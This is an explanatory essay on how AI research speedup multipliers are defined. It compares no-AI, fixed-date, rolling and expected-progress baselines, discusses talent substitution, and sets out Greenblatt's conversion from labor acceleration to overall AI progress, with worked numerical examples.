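# Choosing the Baseline for an AI Research Speedup Multiplier

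## What a research speedup multiplier compares

A research speedup multiplier measures how many times faster research goes because of artificial intelligence (AI). It is the rate of research with AI divided by the rate in a comparison case, called the baseline, that has no AI or weaker AI. A laboratory can truthfully report very different multipliers for the same week, depending on the baseline it picks. Writers mostly apply the multiplier to AI research itself, where a large enough speedup would bring more capable systems sooner. Other names for it include "uplift", "acceleration" and "progress multiplier".

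A multiplier of N means that N weeks of research in the comparison case yield as much as one week with AI. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses the same form for the definition behind the AI 2027 scenario. At 2x, a laboratory does two weeks' worth of research in one week, and at 1.25x it does five days' worth in four. Some sources give percentages instead, which convert differently depending on whether they describe output or time. Output that is 152% higher is a multiplier of 2.52x, while a task that takes 80% less time goes 5x faster.

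A multiplier reported on its own doesn't specify either of the two quantities it compares. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a productivity uplift of 4x from its model Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* that outsiders could not tell what the 4x measured. On one demanding reading, it means that Anthropic's technical staff would need to work four times as many hours, with no drop in quality, to make up for losing AI. Redwood estimated, with low confidence, that the true figure on that reading was about 1.55x.

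A multiplier also describes the pace of research rather than the total progress it produces. If AI doubled the rate of research effort for ten years, algorithms would probably not improve twice as fast for the whole decade, because laboratories would also use up their easy ideas twice as fast. The first timelines model from the forecasting group behind AI 2027 left out this effect, so a permanent 2x uplift permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) corrected this.

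### Compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

AI systems improve for two broad reasons, more compute and algorithmic progress, and a speedup may concern one or both. Compute is the amount of calculation used, and it includes training compute, which produces the final model, and experiment compute, which is used to test research ideas beforehand. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as a fall in the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. The name is a little misleading because better training data also lower this requirement and may account for most of the gain.

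Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A laboratory that triples its training compute, and whose new algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, has six times the effective compute. The idea requires some measure of capability, as AI Futures Project points out in its 2026 update, because "the same result" has to mean the same score on something. It is also a simplification, because the efficiency gain can depend on the scale of training. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer (the design behind current language models) needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a small training scale and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger.

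Estimates of the pace are rough. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of about 10x a year for algorithmic progress alone, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give roughly 10x a year for effective compute as a whole, which implies a lower figure for algorithms alone. Because these gains multiply, "twice as fast" means that each tenfold gain takes half as long. If efficiency normally rises tenfold in a year, a 2x speedup produces a tenfold gain in six months and a hundredfold gain in a year, not a twentyfold one.

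### Six quantities behind one word

Task speedup, the narrowest quantity, is how much less time a given list of tasks takes with AI. But people with AI take up different tasks, some of which are worth little, so value uplift measures how much more useful work a person produces once they have changed what they do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has worked out this distinction in detail (METR, 2026). When it surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording.

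Serial and parallel labor acceleration express AI's help in terms of human staff. Serial labor acceleration is the factor by which everyone would have to work faster, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, to be as productive without AI as they are with it. Parallel labor acceleration is the factor by which headcount would have to grow to match that productivity without AI, if the new staff were as skilled as the current staff. Redwood Research judges doubling headcount to be much less useful than doubling everyone's speed, so the same AI system should have a higher parallel figure than serial figure. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* also separates serial time, number of researchers and compute when comparing imaginary companies.

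AI R&D speedup is how much faster algorithms improve because of AI, at a stated level of compute. It is smaller than serial labor acceleration because researchers who work faster still wait for experiments. Overall AI progress also includes gains from larger training runs, which AI assistance does little to speed up in the short run. Using Redwood Research's rough constants, 4x serial labor acceleration translates to about 2.15x for AI R&D and 1.75x for overall progress. Two figures for the same company can therefore differ without contradicting each other. For example, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, estimated serial acceleration at Anthropic at more than 2x, while Anthropic had described the effect on its overall pace as "well short of" a doubling.

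A forecaster who wants to know when some capability will arrive needs the speedup in overall AI progress. Nobody can observe this directly, because no laboratory has an otherwise identical counterpart that works without AI. Among the quantities that people inside a laboratory can try to estimate, serial labor acceleration is the best substitute, because it counts all of their work and can be used directly in models of progress. Task speedup is easier to measure but less closely related to the overall speedup. METR considers even a sound value figure for each employee only a proxy, because it leaves out changes in how the organization works and any research that AI systems do on their own.

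### Four baselines

Even when the numerator is settled, the denominator can vary. A no-AI baseline is the pace at which the same researchers would work without AI assistance, so comparing against it shows how much of the present pace depends on AI. Redwood Research's version also allows AI systems from 2020, presumably because they helped so little with research that including them hardly changes the result.

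A fixed-date baseline compares research speed with what researchers could achieve using the tools of one named year. It shows how much the pace has changed since then, and it suits safety thresholds because the baseline stays the same. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, includes a self-improvement category. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level in that category when it helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineering assistant would, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline".

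With a rolling baseline, the researchers in the comparison case have last year's tools, so that case improves every year and the multiplier measures how much the newest tools added. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares successive models in this way, dividing the 4x for Mythos Preview by the 2.52x that Anthropic had reported for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and concludes that the new model is 59% better for productivity.

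An expected-progress baseline is the pace that a past trend or a model predicts, whatever produced that trend. A forecaster can use it to check whether progress has been faster than predicted. The simplest prediction is that an earlier pace will continue. Davidson and Houlden use this kind of baseline when they estimate that AI able to automate AI research would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement, as quoted in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, is similarly defined as a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

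That last comparison differs from a fixed-date baseline because the pace of 2024 came from that year's staff and compute as well as its tools. Growth in staff, compute or tools can raise the ratio unless someone separates out the part due to AI. A recent trend also doesn't show what people would have done without AI. AI Futures Project used to treat the current pace as equal to a human-only pace when calibrating its model, but stopped in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the work noticeably.

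### One laboratory, four multipliers

Suppose a laboratory's staff, compute and tasks never change. Without AI, it does one unit of research a week. It does 1.2 units with the tools of 2024, 1.5 with those of 2025 and 2.4 with those of 2026. Its managers had planned for 2026 by assuming that the gain from 2024 to 2025 would repeat. That gain was 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25x, so they expected 1.5 × 1.25 = 1.875 units a week.

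| Baseline | Comparison case | Units per week in that case | Multiplier in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI assistance | 1.0 | 2.4x |
| Fixed date | Tools of 2024 | 1.2 | 2.0x |
| Rolling | Tools of 2025 | 1.5 | 1.6x |
| Expected progress | The plan for 2026 | 1.875 | 1.28x |

All four figures are based on the same output of 2.4 units a week. The last depends on the planners' forecast as much as on the tools. If they had expected 3 units a week, the multiplier would have been 0.8x, even though AI more than doubles the laboratory's pace of research.

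Rolling figures can be misread in a similar way. If the tools of 2027 are no better than those of 2026, the rolling multiplier for 2027 is 1x, even though the laboratory still does 2.4 units a week and would drop to about 42% of that pace without AI. A rolling multiplier of 1x therefore means that the pace is steady, but doesn't measure whether AI helps. If the rolling multiplier instead stays at 1.6x, the speedup over no AI compounds to 3.84x in 2027 and 6.1x in 2028.

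### When yearly ratios multiply back

In the example, multiplying the yearly ratios gives the speedup over the no-AI baseline: 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.6 = 2.4. Each intermediate rate is the numerator of one ratio and the denominator of the next, so it cancels. The rates cancel only if "the laboratory with 2025 tools" means the same thing in both ratios, with the same tasks, staff and compute.

The choice of tasks is the easiest part of the comparison to overlook. In an example from METR, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code), and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still spends half the day on each activity and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work, four of each, would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a speedup of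 1.33x. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, a speedup of 1.5x.

A year later in the illustration, AI has again halved the time for a pull request, and the engineer produces sixteen of them. METR's formula for the value of a day's output is the square root of documents times pull requests.

| What the engineer compares | First year | Second year | Product | Second year directly against no AI |
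|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the original task list | 1.33x | 1.2x | 1.6x | 1.6x |
| Time for each year's new task list | 1.5x | 1.5x | 2.25x | 2.5x |
| Value of the output | 1.41x | 1.41x | 2x | 2x |

Task speedups from successive years can be correctly multiplied together only if the task list stays fixed. Value uplift can still be multiplied across years when the tasks change, but only because the same formula for value applies throughout. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) connects the difference between the old and new lists to the theory of price indices, where shopping baskets from before and after a price change give different measures of that change. Some developers in METR's experiments said they attempted different kinds of tasks once they had AI agents, and METR (2026) warned that its time differences might not represent differences in value.

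Multiplying successive speedups also overstates AI's effect if they include growth in staff or compute. Suppose hiring and new hardware alone would have raised the example laboratory's output 1.3 times between 2025 and 2026. Combined with the 1.6x gain from AI, its output rises 1.6 × 1.3 = 2.08 times. A manager who credits all of that growth to AI and multiplies it by the previous year's 1.5x gets a speedup of 3.12x over no AI, when the correct figure is 2.4x.

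Giving both sides of the yearly comparison 2026 resources removes this error but can leave a smaller one, because a tool's value depends on the resources available. Kokotajlo and Lifland observe that AI systems use abundant compute better than people do, so adding compute can raise a multiplier while the AI stays the same. If the 2025 tools would give 1.6x in the enlarged laboratory, and the 2026 tools still give 2.4x, the rolling figure is 2.4 / 1.6 = 1.5x. Multiplying that by the 1.5x that the smaller laboratory reported in 2025 gives 2.25x, which is less than the true 2.4x.

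Published numbers seldom meet these conditions. METR's survey comes fairly close, since the same people answered with the same wording for each date. They put their value uplift over no AI at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. Dividing each figure by the one before gives rolling figures of about 1.54x and 1.25x, so respondents expected AI to help more in total but the yearly gain to shrink. However, the ratio of two medians may not match the typical person's own ratio. The 59% improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is a weaker comparison because the earlier figure, 2.52x, is an ordinary average of 16 answers, while the later one is a geometric mean from a poll of 130 people. A geometric mean gives less weight to very high answers, so using one for the earlier survey would have lowered the 2.52x and made the improvement look larger.

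## The company without AI: its tools and its staff

Kokotajlo and Lifland give the fullest published definition of a speedup multiplier, which they call the AI R&D progress multiplier. Their April 2025 takeoff forecast uses it to estimate how quickly AI would go from automating coding to outperforming people at every cognitive task. They first estimated how many years people alone would need to reach each milestone, then shortened those estimates according to how much AI would speed up the work.

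The definition compares two versions of the leading AI project. One operates as normal, using AI to speed up algorithmic progress, and the other may not use AI for that purpose. Neither may expand its compute by much. The appendix suggests letting total computing power grow by about 1% and the largest training run by at most 1%, which leaves just enough room to try out improved algorithms. As before, the multiplier is N, the number of weeks the version without AI needs to match one week of algorithmic progress by the version with it. Only work aimed mainly at algorithmic progress counts, so the multiplier measures the speedup in AI R&D, not the productivity gain of the whole company.

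### What AI may still do in the company without it

An AI company can't do its research without any AI, because it studies AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore let AI systems play a "static role" in the version of the company without AI. Researchers may experiment on models and use them for fixed steps in training, such as writing synthetic data (text or problems for another model to learn from) or distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. But the models may not improve the training process, suggest or rank ideas for experiments, or help researchers run experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland want to credit AI only for the kinds of work that human researchers do now.

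Without such an allowance, a company might have no practical way to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train these models partly on material that other models have written or graded. An older model that only graded answers would then get credit for an enormous research speedup, which is not what most people mean when they ask how much AI helps researchers.

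The drawback is that gains from the static role appear in both versions of the company and cancel out. Suppose a new model makes algorithmic progress 1.3x faster when used in an existing recipe for synthetic data, and another 1.5x faster by helping with coding. The combined speedup is 1.95x, but the multiplier under this definition is only 1.5x.

The boundary is also blurry. Kokotajlo and Lifland do want to count AI systems that build richer and harder training environments, which are sets of practice tasks with a way to score them. So following a recipe for training data is static but devising a better one isn't, and a model that writes a million varied practice problems arguably does some of each.

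### Where diminishing returns enter

The multiplier accounts for limited compute but not for research getting harder as people use up the easy ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast includes that effect in its estimates of how long people alone would need.

For example, they assume that reaching an AI as good as the company's median researcher takes about ten years of research at the 2025 pace. Reaching one as good as the best researcher, but faster and in many copies, takes about five more, which raises the total by half, from 10 to 15 years. They define the next milestone as a jump twice as large, so the total must grow by half twice more: 15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75. That leaves 18.75 more years of unaided work, which they round to 19. The 19 years already include the extra difficulty, so lowering the multiplier as well would count it twice.

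They also had a practical reason for the exclusion, since any adjustment would depend heavily on the scale used to measure progress. If a laboratory with AI improves its algorithms a hundredfold in a year and one without AI improves them tenfold, the first has gone twice as far on a logarithmic scale, which counts tenfold steps. On a linear scale, it has gained 11 times as much (99 times the starting level, against 9).

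### Which year's AI counts as none

The comparison case changes within the AI 2027 project, and even within the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary of the definition compares progress with AI to progress "without it", and a table heading calls the comparison "humans-only". The question about N weeks, a few lines below the summary, excludes only AI systems from after 2024.

| Part of the project | AI available in the comparison case |
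|---|---|
| Summary of the takeoff forecast | None |
| Question about N weeks in the same forecast | Systems up to 2024 |
| Survey form | Systems up to 2022 |
| Speedup figures on the scenario's website | Systems of 2022 or 2023 |

When a commenter called ete raised this, Lifland replied that a no-AI baseline is harder to compare with because it is further in the past, and that a baseline close to the present is easiest to picture when thinking about future speedups. He said a recent baseline was also slightly more convenient for modeling. He granted that allowing 2024 systems in the forecasts was confusing and that he perhaps should have used the same date throughout.

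ete's concern was with readers. He or she had taken the website's figures to mean "compared with no AI", expected most people to do the same at a glance, and thought they would underrate how much AI was speeding up progress. The proposed fix was to print the baseline years next to the figures. Lifland thought the survey form should exclude AI from after 2023, but he was unsure about changing the website. The extra words would add complexity, and he doubted that many readers were confused in a way that mattered.

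ete was right about the direction of the error. How large it is depends on how much the older tools helped. If the tools of 2023 made research 1.05x faster than no AI, a website figure of 1.5x is really 1.575x over no AI, and few readers would care about the difference. If a baseline of 2024 tools already gave 1.2x, as in the example laboratory above, 1.5x becomes 1.8x and the gain rises from 50% to 80%. The same correction would turn a forecast of 5x into 6x, which is small compared with the uncertainty in any such forecast. The date therefore matters most for present-day figures, which are also the ones that people can check.

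The shorthand is hard to avoid, even for someone who knows the definition. In a later interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the scenario's 1.5x figure for early 2026 meant software progress was that much faster "compared to if it were just humans". Lifland's argument for using a recent year as the baseline weakens with time, since by late 2026 a researcher had to remember how work went with tools from at least two years earlier.

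### When AI takes the place of researchers

The baseline also depends on who works at the comparison company. The real company may employ fewer people, or different ones, because it has AI, so its current employees may not be the right staff for the comparison. This effect, called talent substitution, can make the multiplier rise while research slows down.

In the simplest case, AI labor just adds to human labor. A company has 1,000 researchers, each of whom does one unit of research a year, and AI that does as much as 1,000 more. It produces 2,000 units a year, twice what its researchers would produce alone. It then dismisses 500 researchers and keeps the AI.

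| What the company does | Output with AI | Comparison staff, working without AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 1,000 researchers | 2,000 | The same 1,000 | 2x |
| Dismisses 500 | 1,500 | The remaining 500 | 3x |
| Dismisses 500 | 1,500 | The original 1,000 | 1.5x |
| Keeps 1,000, but would have hired 200 more without AI | 2,000 | The 1,200 it would have had | 1.67x |

After the dismissals, output has fallen by a quarter, but the speedup measured against the remaining staff has risen from 2x to 3x. Measured against the original 1,000 researchers, it has dropped to 1.5x. The effect in the last row is easier to miss because nobody leaves. AI does the work of 1,000 people, but the company would have hired 200 more people without it, so the net gain is 800 units, not 1,000.

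The distortion grows as AI improves. If AI and human output add together, the multiplier relative to current staff is 1 + A/H, where A is the AI's output and H is the output of the human staff alone. If AI produces 99,000 units and 1,000 people produce one unit each, the multiplier is 100x. Dismissing half the staff cuts total output by 0.5%, from 100,000 to 99,500 units, but nearly doubles the multiplier to 199x. Kokotajlo and Lifland worried in particular about this case, where AI researchers are far better than people and the multiplier depends mostly on how many people remain on the payroll.

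The distortion in the table comes from AI replacing people rather than making each of them more productive. If AI instead doubled what each person produces, dismissing half the staff would leave the ratio to current staff at 2x, and output would fall back to the 1,000 units that the full staff produced without AI.

An OpenAI survey shows how much this assumption matters. For *Research acceleration* (2026), the company asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks largely on their own) for three months. The median answer in terms of staff was 40% of their team's headcount. Suppose that 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them. If the agents' work adds to the staff's, the agents do the work of 40 people, and the full team of 100 would get a multiplier of 1.4x. If the agents multiply each person's output,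 the multiplier is 1 / 0.6, or 1.67x. The survey answer is consistent with both figures.

### A reference company in place of the real one

Kokotajlo and Lifland's remedy is to replace the real company's staff with a projected one. They project the researchers and compute of OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in their scenario, from past growth trends, as though AI had automated none of the research. They then calculate every company's multiplier by comparing this same staff and compute with and without that company's latest AI systems. Any new researchers in the projection get time to settle in.

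Dismissals can't affect the result because the projected staff appear on both sides. With a projected staff of 1,000 in the example above, the multiplier is 2x before and after the dismissals. If the trend pointed to 1,200 researchers, the multiplier would be (1,200 + 1,000) / 1,200, or 1.83x. The table gives 1.67x because only the comparison company gets the extra 200 people there. Kokotajlo and Lifland are in effect asking what the AI would add to a standard company, whereas 1.67x is how much faster one real company works than it would have without AI.

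They chose this mainly so that the multiplier changes only when the AI does. If each company used its own staff, two companies with identical AI could report very different figures, and one company's figure would change whenever it hired or dismissed people or bought a lot of compute. They use the same projection to define their milestones. A "superhuman coder" requires, among other things, enough compute to run 30 agents for every human researcher. A company with 1,000 researchers would need compute for 30,000 agents, and without the projection it could halve that requirement by dismissing half its staff.

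They admit that the remedy sacrifices "relevance to the particular situation" and call it the "least bad solution" they found. In the example, the company produces 1,500 units after dismissing 500 people, but applying the reference multiplier of 2x to its original output gives 2,000. Using the multiplier to predict this company's research would therefore overestimate it by a third. In the appendix, they warn against this use, noting that the figure applies to the projected labor supply and not to the people who actually work at the company.

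### Evidence that AI has changed hiring

How much talent substitution distorts real figures depends on whether AI companies already hire differently. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that the junior share of the company's technical hiring shrank while AI agents took on more work. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires after early 2025, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. In an April 2026 survey, roughly one in three of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and one in five of its software engineering managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people.

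The company as a whole, though, tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV, which also reports that technical hiring rose in absolute terms. Astera's Russian-language account, *В Anthropic доля начинающих технических специалистов снизилась до 9%*, reports that technical departments fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce over a year. If those two periods roughly match, the technical staff grew by a factor of about 2.75. The number of junior technical employees must then have risen too, even though their share fell.

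Astera notes that Wilmers and colleagues could not establish a direct causal link between AI and hiring, because business growth and changing priorities affected hiring at the same time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), citing a Guardian article, reports that outside researchers have also questioned the study's motives and framing. The Guardian article said that Anthropic might soon list on the stock market.

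The managers' answers are better evidence of substitution than the junior share, since they concern hiring less because of AI. But they don't measure how much hiring fell. Suppose a third of managers, responsible for a third of all hiring, each hired half as many people as they otherwise would have. Total hiring would be a sixth lower. A company of 1,000 researchers that hired 600 of them in the past year would have hired 720 without AI and would now have 1,120 researchers. A multiplier of 2x against current staff would become 1.79x, which is a noticeable correction but doesn't overturn the result.

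The company without AI could even be smaller than the real one, because AI that speeds up research may bring in revenue that pays for more researchers. If the company without AI would have employed 800 people, an output of 2,000 units gives a multiplier of 2.5x. According to a passage of the study quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, Anthropic "has hired less per dollar of revenue" than earlier large technology companies. That doesn't show whether the company would have had more or fewer staff without AI, since revenue may have grown for reasons unrelated to needing fewer staff.

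Other reports also describe expansion. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cites data from the venture capital firm SignalFire that put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of other companies in talent growth. Financial Express' *Amid Anthropic rivalry, OpenAI to go against layoff boom* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, with research among the departments due to expand. AI may still be substituting for staff, since a company can grow quickly and still hire fewer people than it would have without AI. But the growth suggests that, for now, researchers who were never hired because of AI are a bigger concern than researchers who were dismissed because of it.

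The evidence that companies hire different people is stronger. NDTV reports that Anthropic's hiring managers noted a candidate's record with AI tools in about 5% of assessments for technical roles in 2024, and that the rate had tripled by 2026. The managers also put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on specific technical expertise. Some of the people they hired may be excellent at directing agents but no better than average at working alone. If so, today's staff without AI would do worse than the staff Anthropic would have hired if AI didn't exist, and using today's staff as the baseline would overstate the speedup. A larger share of experienced people would have the opposite effect, because they would probably get more done without AI than the juniors they replaced.

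Companies also publish ratios of agent work to human work, which show the staffing problem most plainly. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's interactive agents worked six hours for every employee hour by August 2026. OpenAI's *the work now within reach* reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organization. If OpenAI dismissed half its researchers and the agents did the same amount of work, that ratio would double to 6.2 with no extra research done. An agent's hour also isn't equivalent to a person's hour, so neither ratio is a speedup.

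The agents probably could not carry on as before without the staff who direct them. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck for agent output, and TechRadar reports that in interactive sessions Claude spends about 80% of the time waiting for a person. A company with this bottleneck would lose much of its agents' output if it dismissed those staff. The example in which AI labor is simply added to human labor therefore overstates what a company could produce after dismissing researchers in 2026, although it may become more accurate if agents need less direction.

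Growth this fast also makes the projected workforce hard to estimate. OpenAI's plan implies about 1.8 times as many employees in a year, while Anthropic's workforce tripled. A reference company that starts with 1,000 researchers would have about 1,800 a year later at the first rate and 3,000 at the second. If its AI then did the work of another 3,000 researchers, the multiplier would be about 2.7x at the first rate and 2x at the second. Using a projected workforce removes the effect of any one company's staffing decisions, but it makes the multiplier depend on which growth trend the forecaster extends.

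### Discoveries that people alone would never make

A projected workforce doesn't help as a baseline for work that people could never do. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise this puzzle when they discuss how high the multiplier could go. At 100x, AI does in a year what would take unaided people a century. But they expect AI eventually to make discoveries that human civilization never could, just as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. No amount of time without AI would then be enough, so the multiplier would be infinite.

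They say they aren't sure how to handle this, but they tentatively suggest treating a huge figure such as 1,000,000x as a loose average across fields of research, where the multiplier is 1,000x in some fields, much higher in others and infinite in the rest. It can't be an ordinary average, because an average that includes infinity is infinite.

The multiplier can be finite if progress in one field can make up for a lack of progress in another. Suppose AI produces 1,000 units of progress a year in each of two fields, while people working in both would produce one unit in the first and none in the second. If all units count equally, AI produces 2,000 units for every one that people produce, and the multiplier is 2,000x. If people have to match the discoveries in both fields, it is infinite. The appendix seems to favor a finite figure, because Kokotajlo and Lifland ask readers to reduce differences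 between research agendas to a single dimension. The size of the multiplier depends on how much progress in one field is worth in terms of another, which they don't specify.

The comparison becomes hard to picture even at large finite multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a fixed human workforce with fixed hardware would need 95 years for the last step in their forecast, which ends with AI that is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. Their 80% range runs from 2.4 years to a million, though they think the upper end is probably too high. This problem affects present-day multipliers much less, because most of the research tasks that AI now speeds up are ones people did without it a few years ago.

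## Compute: from faster researchers to faster progress

If compute stays fixed, a laboratory's progress multiplier is smaller than its labor multiplier, because faster researchers still wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes six weeks of thinking and coding and then four weeks of computation. If the staff work four times as fast, their part takes 1.5 weeks and the project takes 5.5 weeks instead of ten, a speedup of only 1.8x. The size of the gap depends on how much extra thinking time lets staff run fewer or smaller experiments, and researchers disagree widely about that.

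### Greenblatt's conversion

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published a simple conversion in April 2026, in the same essay that questioned Anthropic's 4x figure. He starts from a case without bottlenecks: if everyone works X times faster and experiment compute also grows X times, algorithms improve X times faster. He then divides the credit between the two inputs:

R&D speed = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

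Each input is a multiple of its level in the comparison case, so unchanged compute counts as 1. An exponent of 0.55 means a 1% gain in labor speed raises the rate of research by about 0.55%. Doubling labor speed alone multiplies the rate of research by 1.46, doubling compute alone multiplies it by 1.37, and doubling both multiplies it by 2.

With 4x serial labor acceleration and fixed compute, R&D speed is 4^0.55, or about 2.15x. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect in this model. Overall progress is therefore (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3, which he gives as about 1.75x. Doubling overall progress requires 2.5x R&D speed, because (2/3 × 2.5) + 1/3 = 2. Reaching that R&D speed takes about 5.3x serial labor acceleration. Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic is 1.55x serial labor acceleration, which gives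 about 1.27x R&D speed and 1.18x overall progress.

He isn't sure of the exponents, and considers 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse.

| Labor exponent | Compute exponent | R&D speed at 4x labor | Overall progress at 4x labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.64x | 2.09x |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 2.15x | 1.75x |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.52x | 1.34x |

So the same 4x could mean that AI has more than doubled the pace of progress or raised it by a third. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about 30x.

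Greenblatt's exponents are judgments, but company budgets offer a rough check. If the formula has the right form, an organization that spends efficiently will spend a share of its budget on each input equal to that input's exponent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this method for research in general, and sets the exponent on cognitive labor at 0.7 because labor makes up about 70% of R&D spending. AI companies seem to spend relatively more on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. That cost includes the final training runs, so labor's share of research spending alone may differ. Still, budgets offer some support for both of Greenblatt's alternatives but don't narrow his range.

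### When compute grows as well

Greenblatt's formula also shows how much of a year's speedup comes from new chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total number of AI chips grows about 3.3x a year, presumably adjusted for their power. If a laboratory's experiment compute grew that fast, its research would go 3.3^0.45, or 1.71, times faster without any AI assistance. A laboratory that also had 4x labor acceleration would be 2.15 × 1.71 = 3.7x faster than the year before, but only the factor of 2.15 would come from AI. In practice, diminishing returns would make the increase smaller.

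Training compute causes a similar problem in measures of overall progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold at which AI progress runs at double its expected rate. A footnote gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows 9x. At double the rate, two years of that progress would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81x.

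To reach 81x when training compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27x, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. With Greenblatt's exponent, a threefold R&D speedup needs about 7.4 times as much labor. But a laboratory could also reach 81x in other ways.

| Growth in training compute | Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Pace of algorithmic progress |
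|---|---|---|
| 3x | 27x | Three times the usual |
| 9x | 9x | Twice the usual |
| 27x | 3x | The usual |

In the last row, overall progress has doubled even though algorithms are improving no faster. This is why Anthropic also asks in the policy whether automation, rather than more staff or compute, plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. It adds in the footnote that doubling researchers' productivity isn't the same as doubling the rate of progress.

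Sometimes a forecaster wants a speedup estimate to include the effect of compute growth. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much faster software would improve after AI had automated all AI research, if compute kept growing at a constant rate. Today, the research workforce grows only as fast as companies can hire. After automation, it would grow with compute, because more chips can run more AI researchers. Larger training runs can also make each AI researcher more productive. Better software would also produce better AI researchers, who would improve the software further. If this feedback loop has strength r, with r below 1, it multiplies the speedup by 1 / (1 − r), so a strength of 0.5 doubles the speedup.

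Davidson's quick best guesses give a 3.3x speedup for software. He assumes that software accounts for half of AI progress, so the overall speedup is 0.5 + (0.5 × 3.3), or about 2.1x. With Greenblatt's two-thirds share, it would be 2.5x. Neither result is comparable with the 1.75x above, because part of Davidson's speedup comes from chips that the company hasn't bought yet. The comparison case gets the same chips but can't use them to run AI researchers.

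### How much labor would double the pace

Published estimates of the labor acceleration needed to double overall progress range from about 5x to about 40x. Greenblatt's central estimate is 5.3x, and he thinks the AI Futures Project model would give around 8x. Anthropic reported a 4x uplift from its staff survey and estimated that a doubling would need uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40x. Greenblatt was very skeptical of that estimate. With his constants, a 40x labor acceleration would make overall progress 5.4x faster.

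The gap looks less strange when we consider that the share of progress attributed to algorithms also differs. In Anthropic's 9x example, compute and algorithms contribute equally, whereas Greenblatt attributes two thirds of progress to algorithms.

| Labor exponent | Labor for 2x overall, if algorithms are two thirds of progress | Labor for 2x overall, if they are half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7x | 4.8x |
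| 0.55 | 5.3x | 7.4x |
| 0.3 | 21x | 39x |

An even split and Greenblatt's own low exponent would therefore produce almost exactly the figure he disputes, though Anthropic may not have used those values. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic was relying on an unpublished model, and asked the company to publish it or let outsiders review it.

The dispute may also be partly about what the 4x measures. Greenblatt allows that it may reflect respondents' general impression, in which case "ten times the present uplift" means ten times a survey score. If an answer of 4x corresponded to a true labor acceleration of 1.55x, ten times the true acceleration would be about 16x.

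Experiment compute also affects timeline forecasts. In the model behind AI 2027, labor was the only input to software progress. When AI Futures Project added experiment compute in its December 2025 update, that change alone made its forecast date for a superhuman coder about a year later.

### Whether labor can replace compute

Greenblatt's formula assumes that enough extra labor can always make up for a lack of compute, though at a worsening rate. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labor that an organization uses when their relative price changes by 1%. His formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of 1. Labor can replace compute more easily if the elasticity is above 1, when the inputs are called substitutes, but if it is below 1 they are complements, and a fixed amount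 of compute caps the speed of research however fast the staff work.

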